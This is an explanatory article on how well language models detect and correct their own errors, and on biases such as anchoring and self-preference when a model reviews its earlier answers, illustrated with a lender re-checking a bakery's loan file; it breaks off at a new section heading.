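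1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Tsui measured models' "blind spot", the percentage by which their recovery rate falls when an error is in their own reply instead of a user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of users' errors and 28% of identical errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without long reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. The blind spot appeared in both trivial sums and longer mathematical solutions, so difficulty alone can't explain it.

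Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, without any training. The word contains no information about arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In ordinary collections of example conversations, the typical reply contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that introduce a correction, while in two collections generated by reasoning models, it contains 30 and 170.

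The result is less striking for errors that models make on their own. When Tsui moved such errors from the model's reply to a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They missed the rest in both places, perhaps because they didn't know the right answer. Planted errors seem considerably easier to find than natural ones.

The set-up also differs from the bakery's loop because Tsui's models continued a reply that already contained the error. The lender's software starts a new request on Tuesday and would normally put Monday's decision in the message to the model, which is closer to the version of the test where the error was in the user's message. The 64.5% figure therefore applies better to a model that makes a mistake partway through an answer than to one that reads its answer the next day.

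Recognising an error and repairing it are also fairly separate abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* tested DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku on 500 relatively complex school mathematics problems, then gave each model back only its own wrong solutions. GPT-3.5 judged 81.5% of its wrong solutions to be incorrect, and Claude only 10.1%. When prompted to check each step and correct any errors, however, GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8% and Claude 29.1%. Claude probably often solved the problem again without noticing the error. Because the models never saw their correct solutions in this test, GPT-3.5's high detection rate may partly reflect a tendency to reject any solution.

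DeepSeek solved 94% of the problems but repaired only five of its 30 errors (16.7%). The paper's error-depth hypothesis attributes the low repair rate to the kind of errors stronger models make, a larger share of which are flawed reasoning rather than slips. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's repair rate is 6% to 35%, which contains the whole interval for GPT-3.5. The models also classified their own errors as calculation, logic or misreading, so the evidence about depth relies on the kind of self-assessment that proved unreliable in the same experiment.

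In another part of the experiment, the model first guessed which step was wrong and then received this guess as a hint. The hints reduced repairs to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8% for Claude. For these two weaker models, a confident hint about the wrong step was apparently worse than no hint. The paper concludes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight.

### Answers that are easy to check

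Review works much better when answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* with some of the newest models in studies of self-correction, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. One task was SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must find true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the conditions one by one. Another was the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it.

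Each model reviewed each of its answers once, at temperature 0 and with no outside feedback. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that each model changed to wrong ones and the share of initially wrong answers that it corrected.

| Model | SAT: correct answers lost | SAT: wrong answers repaired | Exam: correct answers lost | Exam: wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 6% | 50% | 63% | 10% |
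| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 74% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% | 68% | 63% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1% | 58% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (SAT), Gemini 2.5 Pro (exam) | 0% | 100% | 27% | 16% |

On SAT, the models behaved almost like the perfect verifier in the accuracy formula. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude's from 75.6% to 93.6%.

Accuracy also rose for every model on the exam, but the reason is much less reassuring. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 77% of its correct answers, yet its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5% because it had so few correct answers to begin with that fixing a small share of its many wrong ones more than made up for the loss. If a lender's system that is right 90% of the time behaved the same way, it would become far less accurate.

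These results also bear on the error-depth hypothesis. On BBEH, a set of open-ended reasoning tasks, the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, repaired about 9% of its errors, while the others repaired between 14% and 24%. On SAT, Gemini repaired all its errors, although only 3% of its initial answers were wrong. So a strong model's remaining errors can be hard for it to repair, but not where it can check them easily.

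Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easily someone could verify the answers in each part of BBEH. The correlation between these ratings and the average gain from review was 0.65. Review either didn't help or made results worse on film recommendations, which scored low for both verifiability and reasoning. This evidence is only suggestive, because the ratings come from language models and the correlation covers one test collection.

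In the word game Codenames, which has no single right answer, the player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of reviews and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89, while the other four models improved. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a warning that something is wrong with the prompt or the task. A lender could watch for this sign without knowing which of its decisions were correct.

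The bakery's file contains both kinds of question. A model can easily check whether 14,000 divided by 10,000 exceeds 1.25, so a review should catch a slip there. But whether the 14,000 euros are really free cash depends on what the payments were for, and nothing in Monday's note would help a model work that out.

### Feedback from outside the model

External feedback can make up for a model's poor judgment of its own work if the feedback concerns the part that is wrong. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared 11 correction methods in a benchmark called CorrectBench, using about 100 questions from each of seven datasets and averaging the results over models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

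The most informative comparison involves Reflexion, which Tie and colleagues ran both with and without external tools. Without tools, it lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 86.5% to 67.6%, and on common-sense questions from 80.0% to 63.9%. Tie and colleagues think that weaker models without tools get stuck on wrong answers. With tools, accuracy rose by only two or three points, to 89.9% and 82.2%. Access to tools does not guarantee improvement, since CRITIC, another method that uses them, lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 9 points.

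CorrectBench reports its largest gains on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7% without external feedback. This increase may not reflect intrinsic self-correction. GPQA questions normally have four options, so blind guessing should score about 25%. A first score below that suggests that something other than difficulty was lowering accuracy, perhaps answers in a form that the grader could not read, and the second attempt may only have fixed that problem. The paper also gives two figures for another method's gain on GPQA, 18.85 points in its main table and 23.24 in its text. These results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

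The simplest baseline in CorrectBench was a prompt that told the model to reason step by step before answering. Without any review, it scored 92.0% on school mathematics, slightly above Self-Refine's 91.7%, but it did worse than plain answers on several other datasets, including programming. A developer who sees a benefit from review should check whether a better first prompt would bring the same benefit with less computation.

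Tools can also help before any review. In *MatSciBench*, the models could write and run Python code while they solved a problem. This raised the accuracy of four of the five models by between 0.7 and 2.7 points and left GPT-4.1 almost unchanged. Self-review, by contrast, lowered the accuracy of four of the five. This suggests that a lender should give the model a calculator when it first makes a decision, rather than wait for a later review.

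Models from 2026 also seem to benefit from exact feedback, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 got near-perfect scores in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. But the software that gives this feedback can only test conditions that someone has written into it. In the bakery example, a calculator would confirm the ratio of 1.4, but the bank's description of the insurance payment would reveal the mistake.

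### Revision inside a chain of thought

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They often question and revise their work as they write it, so much of the review happens before anyone sees a decision. Tests of separate review rounds don't measure this kind of correction.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* tested self-correction by inserting errors into unfinished solutions. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then inserted an error, and the first model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal wage for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B at first continued with 1.5, then wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected the calculation.

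DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, solved 96.4% of school mathematics problems normally and 89.3% after such tampering. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the smaller Gemma 2 27B fell from 90.8% to 12.1%. The paper presents these results as encouraging because even non-reasoning models recovered from some errors without being prompted to look for them, but it acknowledges that planted errors may be unusually easy to notice. The overtime error contradicted a number in the question, whereas the bakery's insurance payment contradicts nothing the model can see unless it goes back to the accounts.

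QwQ 32B Preview, another reasoning model, also solved 66.4% of the tampered problems when it had written the opening itself, but only 24.0% when another model had written it. DeepSeek-R1 showed almost no such difference. The QwQ result matters for systems that pass unfinished work between agents, because a model may be less likely to question reasoning in a style unlike its own.

A model that corrects itself well while reasoning may still lose accuracy when it reviews its answer separately afterwards. Wan and colleagues tested several review methods, for one round each, on five sets of problems, including number puzzles, word sorting, chess and competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1's average accuracy fell from 69% to 61% with Self-Refine and to 55% with Reflexion. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 73% to 70% with Self-Refine and to 72% with Reflexion. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models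 gain little because they may already have corrected what they can during reasoning, but this doesn't explain why R1 lost so much. An outside request for criticism may restart a process that had already reached the right answer, although the experiment can't confirm this.

Wan and colleagues got better results with a different kind of review. In their method, Self-Thought, the model restates the problem as a template of variables, constraints and steps, then solves it again using that template. R1 rose to 72% and o3-mini to 78%. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, went from 34% to 51%. The method relies more on describing the task better than on finding faults in the first answer, so its success fits the earlier finding about weak first prompts. Each year's competition mathematics set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

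### Answer drift and training against it

Longer reasoning also gives a model more opportunities to lose a right answer. In July 2026, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, gave this a precise definition. Suppose that a model states the answers a₁, a₂, …, a_K in the course of its reasoning, and that the right answer is a*. The reasoning shows answer drift if:

a_K ≠ a*, and aᵢ = a* for some i < K

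In other words, the model stated the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one. This is narrower than drift across repeated reviews because it happens within one response and requires a known right answer.

Lee and colleagues at the US bank Capital One first looked for signs of unproductive reasoning. Explicit changes of approach, marked by phrases such as "let me try another way", were more than four times as common in incorrect reasoning as in correct reasoning. In Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B, a small model, accuracy also fell steadily as responses got longer. Hard problems could cause both the length and the errors, but incorrect responses contained more recalculation and self-contradiction even than correct responses of similar length.

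They then tried to train the habit away. Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards good outputs and adjusts the model to make them more likely. A common version, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and gives each attempt a score relative to the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets a normalized score of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so an attempt that found the right answer and later abandoned it teaches the model to avoid the good reasoning as well as the bad.

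The new method, DASH, splits each attempt at the points where the model states an answer and scores the pieces separately. Suppose the right answer is 15, and one attempt states 12, then 15, then 15 again, then 9. The reasoning from 12 to the first 15 gets full positive credit. The repetition gets less credit, so that the model doesn't learn to confirm its answer endlessly. The reasoning from 15 to 9 gets a penalty, which in the basic version grows with the length of that reasoning. The method needs only the correct final answers, not human judgments of individual steps.

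On four sets of competition mathematics, the Nemotron model averaged 55.7% before training, 57.0% after ordinary GRPO, and 57.5% after GRPO with DASH. Dr. GRPO, a revised version of GRPO, reached 58.1% alone and 59.5% with DASH. DASH helped Phi-4-reasoning-plus more, raising its score from 45.4% with GRPO alone to 49.5%. Nemotron's correct solutions also contained about twice as many contradictions that the model later resolved after training with DASH as after GRPO alone. This suggests that DASH reduced harmful second thoughts without suppressing useful ones.

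DASH did not help on every problem set, though. On AIME 2025, which had the most answer drift according to the paper, Dr. GRPO scored 50.3% alone and 47.5% with DASH. If DASH works mainly by preventing drift, it should have helped most there. DASH is a promising way to train models on mathematics, but its usefulness for financial decisions has not yet been tested.

Training for correction can have larger effects on narrower measures. Tsui fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small set of examples) with 5,306 texts in which an error is followed by its correction, and this reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. But in CorrectBench, methods that relied on fine-tuning generally did worse than the other kinds, which Tie and colleagues attribute to smaller models and narrow training goals. Training for correction seems to work best when the later task resembles the examples. Millions of mathematics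 problems have a reliable answer key, but a lender would have to build one from past files, with correct figures and correct decisions under its own rules.

### How far the optimistic reading goes

Optimists argue that models can already correct many of their errors, but that ordinary reviews fail to trigger this ability. The effect of the word "Wait" is good evidence for this, since it worked without teaching the models anything, and DeepSeek-R1's near-complete recovery from planted errors is too. Optimists attribute the poor results of 2023 to older models and clumsy prompts, and they expect training to remove most of the problem.

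Sceptics reply that the favourable results depend on conditions that are rare in practice. Researchers planted the errors, chose puzzles that are easy to verify, or used the answer key to protect correct answers from revision. Kamoi and colleagues raised similar objections to the older literature. Stav and colleagues also did not compare their gains with a vote over independent attempts using the same amount of compute, which is the comparison in which debate lost to voting.

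The disagreement is about whether a model can tell its correct answers from the errors it naturally makes. If it can't, better prompts and longer reasoning only change how often it revises. The sceptical reading is currently safer for a decision like the bakery's, because the evidence for reliable self-correction comes from logic puzzles and mathematics, while the most dangerous error in the bakery's file is a misread payment. The optimistic evidence does justify automatic checks of the arithmetic and of explicit lending rules. A test on real loan files would provide stronger evidence for wider use if it included the correct decisions, kept the models' own errors, and gave the first attempt the same instructions and computing budget as the review.

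## Why a model misjudges its own earlier answer

A model reviewing its own decision may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to spot it, but the material the software gives it can also bias the review. On Tuesday, the bakery's reviewer reads Monday's "approve" and the reasons for it along with the accounts. It may stick to the approval because it made that decision itself, treat the earlier verdict as evidence, or rate the reasons highly because they match its own writing style. There is good evidence that seeing an earlier answer or score distorts a review, but it is much less clear whether models favour their own work because it is theirs.

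### Sticking to a visible answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind study *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then repeated the question, added advice that supposedly came from another model, and asked for a final answer. The researchers had invented the other model, including its answers and accuracy, so they could control both.

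The researchers varied three things in the second prompt. The software showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was blank. The prompt also gave the adviser's accuracy as one of six values from 50% to 100%. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting conditions. When the first answer is hidden, the model no longer has access to it, whereas a person who has just answered a question can't forget the answer on request.

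Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. Most of this difference comes from opposing advice, where it switched 39.2% of the time with its answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. With no advice, it never switched when its answer was visible but, judging from the averages, switched about one time in eight when it was hidden. Those switches came only from sampling and the changed wording of the prompt.

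These rates don't yet show a bias, because fewer random switches could be an advantage. The model's confidence is better evidence. Kumaran and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities the model gave to the two options. When Gemma was shown its own answer and no advice, its confidence in that answer was about 21 percentage points too high, although the prompt contained nothing new about the city. When the answer was hidden, the model's confidence was almost exactly right.

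Further experiments ruled out some simple explanations. The model must have reread the question rather than just copying its earlier answer, because it usually rejected a wrong answer presented as its own. When asked which of two numbers was even, it abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when shown its real, correct answer. It still kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time. The effect also persisted when the model didn't have to weigh text in the prompt against knowledge from training. On questions about invented cities, with all their latitudes listed in the prompt, the model switched 17.2% of the time with its answer visible and 33.2% with it hidden.

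The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. Gemma then switched 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with its own choices. The experiment can't show whether "drive" is the right word, but it does show that a visible answer's effect depends on whose answer the prompt says it is. A lender's software tells the model that the answer is its own whenever it introduces Monday's note as "your earlier decision".

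### Stubborn and easily swayed

To find out whether Gemma changed its mind too much or too little, the researchers compared it with an ideal Bayesian observer, a reasoner that combines its own confidence with the advice exactly as probability theory requires. Suppose the model chose option b with confidence p, and an adviser with accuracy r recommends option a. The ideal confidence in b is then:

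P(b | advice a) = (1 − r) × p / [(1 − r) × p + r × (1 − p)]

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and a 70% accurate adviser disagrees, the probability that the answer is right falls to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%. The model should lower its confidence by 17 points but keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as it should have. In this example, confidence would fall by 43 points to 37%, and the model would switch answers. Supportive advice had nearly the right effect, at 1.095 times the correct change. When Gemma could see its answer, opposing advice still had 2.0 times the correct effect, after the researchers subtracted the boost in confidence from seeing the answer. In the example, confidence would fall by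 34 points to 46%, and the boost of about 21 points would bring it back to 67%. The model would keep its answer with roughly the right confidence, but only because the boost largely offset the overreaction, and both were errors.

This is how one model can be both too reluctant and too quick to change its answer. The table shows how far Gemma's confidence in its first answer exceeded the ideal on average, in percentage points.

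| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees with the first answer | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Opposes the first answer | −30.0 | +8.6 |

Even worthless advice could change Gemma's answer. With two options, an adviser that is right 50% of the time provides no information, so its advice should have no effect. Yet when Gemma could not see its first answer, it switched more often than not if its initial confidence was below 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%, whereas an ideal observer's would be 60% and 70%.

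Kumaran and colleagues propose two separate mechanisms, one that makes a model favour its own answer when that answer is visible and one that gives too much weight to advice that contradicts it. They suggest that training on human ratings may make models too deferential, but simple deference doesn't fully explain the results because it would also lead a model to give too much weight to supportive advice, which Gemma hardly did.

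GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers. GPT-4o gave opposing advice too much weight as well, but the researchers couldn't measure this in o1-preview because they had no access to its probabilities. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and choosing a latitude is much simpler than assessing a loan, so the percentages may not apply to newer models or harder decisions. But the pattern does extend beyond latitudes. A statistical model that the researchers fitted to Gemma's answers on general-knowledge questions also predicted Gemma's changes of answer on school mathematics.

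So the result of the bakery's review may depend on what accompanies the file. If Tuesday's reviewer sees only its own approval, it is likely to become too confident. If the software hides the approval and adds an objection from another system, the reviewer may give in even if the objection has little merit.

### Anchoring on an earlier score

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists have documented it in people since the 1970s. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues at the communications company Infobip (2026) tested whether it also affects models that grade text. Eight models scored 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the criteria. In another, it also described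 the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score, which was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text's quality. Other prompts mentioned a revision but gave no score. The researchers attempted 192,000 evaluations in total.

The table compares the scores with and without the invented record. Cohen's d is the difference in average scores divided by their typical spread, so it can be compared across judges whose scores vary by different amounts.

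| Judge | Change in average score | Cohen's d | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

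Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the record, although the effect was tiny for some. Llama 3.1 8B was the only judge for which the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Larger models were not reliably less affected, since the smallest Llama model's scores shifted clearly, the middle one's hardly at all and the largest one's very little.

"Anchoring" may not be quite the right name for this effect, because an ordinary anchor of 1.0 should pull a score down further than one of 3.9. When GPT-4.1 scored one piece of creative writing in the experiment, the two had almost the same effect. In either case, the probability of a 5 fell from 93% to nearly zero, and the model gave a 4 instead. The drop apparently depended on the presence of a failing record, whatever the number. The experiment can't isolate the score's effect, because the prompt added an attempt number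 along with the score.

An earlier failure is also some evidence of a problem, so a judge that gives a lower score after being told about it is not necessarily irrational. But a lender who pays for a second opinion wants to know what the reviewer would conclude from the accounts alone. If the reviewer partly repeats the first verdict, its agreement is weaker evidence that the verdict was right.

Kapetanovic and colleagues used Infobip's own data to test how this affects decisions with a right answer. An older classifier had sorted messages from marketing campaigns into three compliance categories, and people had supplied the correct labels. When GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong, it corrected 21.6% of them without seeing the old label and 11.3% when it saw the label. The researchers also took 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly and showed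 GPT-4.1 a false label for each. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5%, and it switched to the false label on 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without one.

None of these labels came from GPT-4.1. Presenting Monday's approval as another system's decision might therefore make the model less likely to stick with its own answer, as it did for Gemma, but the approval could still influence the model.

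### The dispute over self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that models favoured their own news summaries, and that this preference was correlated with their ability to recognise them. The finding worried developers because models often grade the text used to train or rank other models. It would also matter to lenders if a model reviewing its own decision were lenient with the reasons it had written.

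A model that often chooses its own answers may simply write better ones. To separate bias from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares each judge with a panel of three other models. It measures bias as the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which the panel picks that answer. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, it preferred its own 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time. The panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, although a comparison with Llama alone would have suggested slight self-preference. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in the same family, chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the panel did.

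The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human judges on only 74 of 100 comparisons. Still, Chen and colleagues found that style accounts for part of the bias. When another model rewrote both answers in the same style, Llama 3.1 8B's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

An April 2026 study avoided the problem of subjective quality by using criteria that software can check. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether answers met specific requirements, such as containing no commas or passing a particular programming test. They looked only at requirements that an answer had failed and calculated:

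ratio = rate at which the judge passes its own failures / average rate at which it passes unrelated models' failures

The self-preference ratio compares how often a model wrongly passes its own failed answers with how often it wrongly passes other models', so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming problems, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5, but 0.8 for Qwen3 235B. On the instruction-following test, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant. A model can have a ratio of 20 and still catch most of its own failures, for example if it wrongly passes 10% of them and 0.5% of other models'. Overall, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct.

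Problem difficulty could explain some of this, because strong models mostly fail on hard problems, where any judge would struggle. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the problems by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next, but GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, which is compatible with no bias. On a medical test with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100.

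In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control. They took questions that a judge had answered badly and measured how strongly it preferred its bad answer to a better one. Then they replaced its answer with another model's bad answer to the same question and measured again. If the judge can't tell good answers from bad, it should often choose the wrong one in both cases. Only the difference between the two measurements can come from self-preference.

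The control removed most of the effect. On competition mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 32.9%, but it gave other models' wrong answers 4.7 points more. Qwen2.5-72B's preference fell from 54.1% to 20.0 points, though it had answered only 20 of the problems incorrectly. Over 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured exceeded the control.

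These results don't necessarily contradict those for GPT-5. Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024, and they too found that larger models tended to have more bias left after the control. But comparing answers to the same question is a better control than grouping problems by difficulty, and applying it to GPT-5's code would help settle the matter.

GPT-5 could also be lenient towards its own code without recognising it. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it in the same way when checking the program. Its wrong code would then look right to it, but code that another model got wrong in a different way would not. Roytburg and colleagues checked for something like this by using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge's. Their results held up, but no such check exists for GPT-5.

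### When the model only has to accept a correction

The dispute so far concerns judges that score or compare answers, but a reviewer may instead have to decide whether to accept a specific correction. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with 85 drafts by four mid-tier models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Each draft broke at least one instruction, and software had confirmed that a small edit would fix the fault. The model that wrote the draft decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit. A different model made the same decision in a new conversation.

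Models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own drafts, while outside models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there is no sign that models reject good edits more often when the draft is their own. When they did reject an edit to their own draft, the reason given was a supposed fault in the edit in 38 of 39 cases and a preference for the original in only one.

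This null result has limits. The outside models' rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, and a strict comparison model can hide bias in the model that wrote the answer. Guey and Bougault also say that their sample can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, and they tested no frontier models. Even so, the result suggests asking a model about a specific point, such as "Should the 3,000-euro insurance payment count as regular income?", rather than asking it to judge its work as a whole with "Is this approval sound?" The lender would first have to know which point to ask about, though.

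Models may also share a preference for text written by any model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, October 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models had written the AI descriptions, so Żatuchin could calculate how much more often each model chose its own text than the text's quality and the model's general preference for AI writing would predict. The difference was only 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). By contrast, the five models each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

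The design would probably have detected a difference of 5 points but not one of 2 or 3. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. He also applied his method to an older experiment in which models chose between retrieved passages and passages written by models, and found a much larger preference for a model's own text, at 14.8 points. But a passage written by a model repeats claims the model would already make, so the model may have favoured the passage for its claims and not its wording.

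The case that models generally prefer their own writing is therefore weak, but there is some evidence that strong models are lenient about their own mistakes. In the bakery example, removing Monday's note will help if the reviewer favours it because it recognises the style. It won't help if the reviewer again mistakes the insurance payment for ordinary income, because the decision will then be wrong with or without the note.

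### Hiding the first answer

The most direct remedy is a blind review, in which the software withholds Monday's decision and reasons from the model, then compares the new decision with Monday's. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related method called Self-Blinding, in which a fresh copy of the model evaluates a decision before seeing context that might bias it.

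The experiment with Gemma supports blind review, since the model's confidence was almost ideal when it saw neither its earlier answer nor any advice. But hiding the answer also made the model more easily swayed by opposing advice. A blind reviewer should therefore record its own decision before it sees another system's objections.

Blind reviews will also disagree with the first decision by chance more often than reviews that show the earlier answer. If the software simply replaces the first decision with the new one, decisions become less stable than they would be with the earlier answer visible. When the software instead treats a disagreement as a reason to check the file, chance differences take time to check but don't by themselves make a correct decision wrong.

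Telling the model to ignore its earlier verdict is a less reliable substitute. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on one summary. The invented record lowered the score by 0.43 points with the normal prompt, 0.46 with an explicit warning to disregard it, and 0.63 with a prompt that required step-by-step analysis. The warning worked better on the compliance messages, where false labels no longer reduced average accuracy, although the uncertainty was about 5 points in either direction.

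Removing the label still worked best for the classifier's 222 mistakes. With the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected 22.5% of them when it saw the wrong label and 29.7% when it didn't. With step-by-step analysis, the figures were 22.5% and 36.9%. However, on the messages that the classifier had got right, the step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.0%, even without a false label.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

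A fresh session removes the conversation in which the model produced its work. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, then compared reviews in the original session with reviews in a new one. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that are real.

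Fresh-session reviews scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session, a statistically robust difference. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the 1.5-point difference between that and a fresh-session review could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper also reported a clear advantage over a single review, but Song withdrew that claim after averaging over three runs and excluding one whose records could not be verified. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, the fresh session ranked first among the four review methods in only one of the three runs.

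A fresh session seems better than a second review in the same conversation, but it may be no better than the first review. All the scores are low, so every method missed many errors, raised many false alarms, or both. *When Does a Second Model Help?* describes a follow-up experiment by Song in which a second round of review increased false alarms by 62%.

A fresh session isn't necessarily a blind review. The bakery's reviewer starts afresh each day and can still see "approve" four times by Friday.

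### Using a different model

A second model has no earlier answer of its own to favor, and it may have information the first lacks. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and was at least as accurate as the individual judges. The judges' quality contributed somewhat more to this than the variety of families did, so a weak reviewer from another company is a poor replacement for a strong one.

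The second model should still come from a different family if possible. Żatuchin summarises two other studies from 2026 that found judges favouring related models by roughly 3 to 12 points. His reanalysis suggests that the second model should also work from the accounts alone, because if models share a preference for AI writing, reviewers from several companies may accept a fluent but mistaken loan note.

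Shared errors limit how many mistakes a second model can catch. Suppose a lender has 100 files with a one-off payment like the bakery's, and the first model misreads 10 of them. If the second model also has a 10% error rate and its mistakes are independent, it will misread about one of those 10, and comparing the two models' answers will expose the other nine. But if both models tend to make the same mistake, the second may misread six of the 10, and those six will go unnoticed because the models agree. The lender has to test the second model on past files that the first model got wrong, because the second model's overall accuracy doesn't show how many errors the two share.

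Disagreement between two models is useful even if neither is reliable enough to settle it. Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference when they removed the criteria on which judges often disagreed, so disagreement can show when to put less trust in a model's judgment of its own work. The first model shouldn't have the final say when the two disagree, because Gemma gave opposing advice far too much weight even when the adviser was no better than chance. If a second model declines the bakery's loan, the software should keep both verdicts and get the bank's description of the 3,000 euros before anyone asks either model to reconsider.

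## Belief changes that the evidence does not justify

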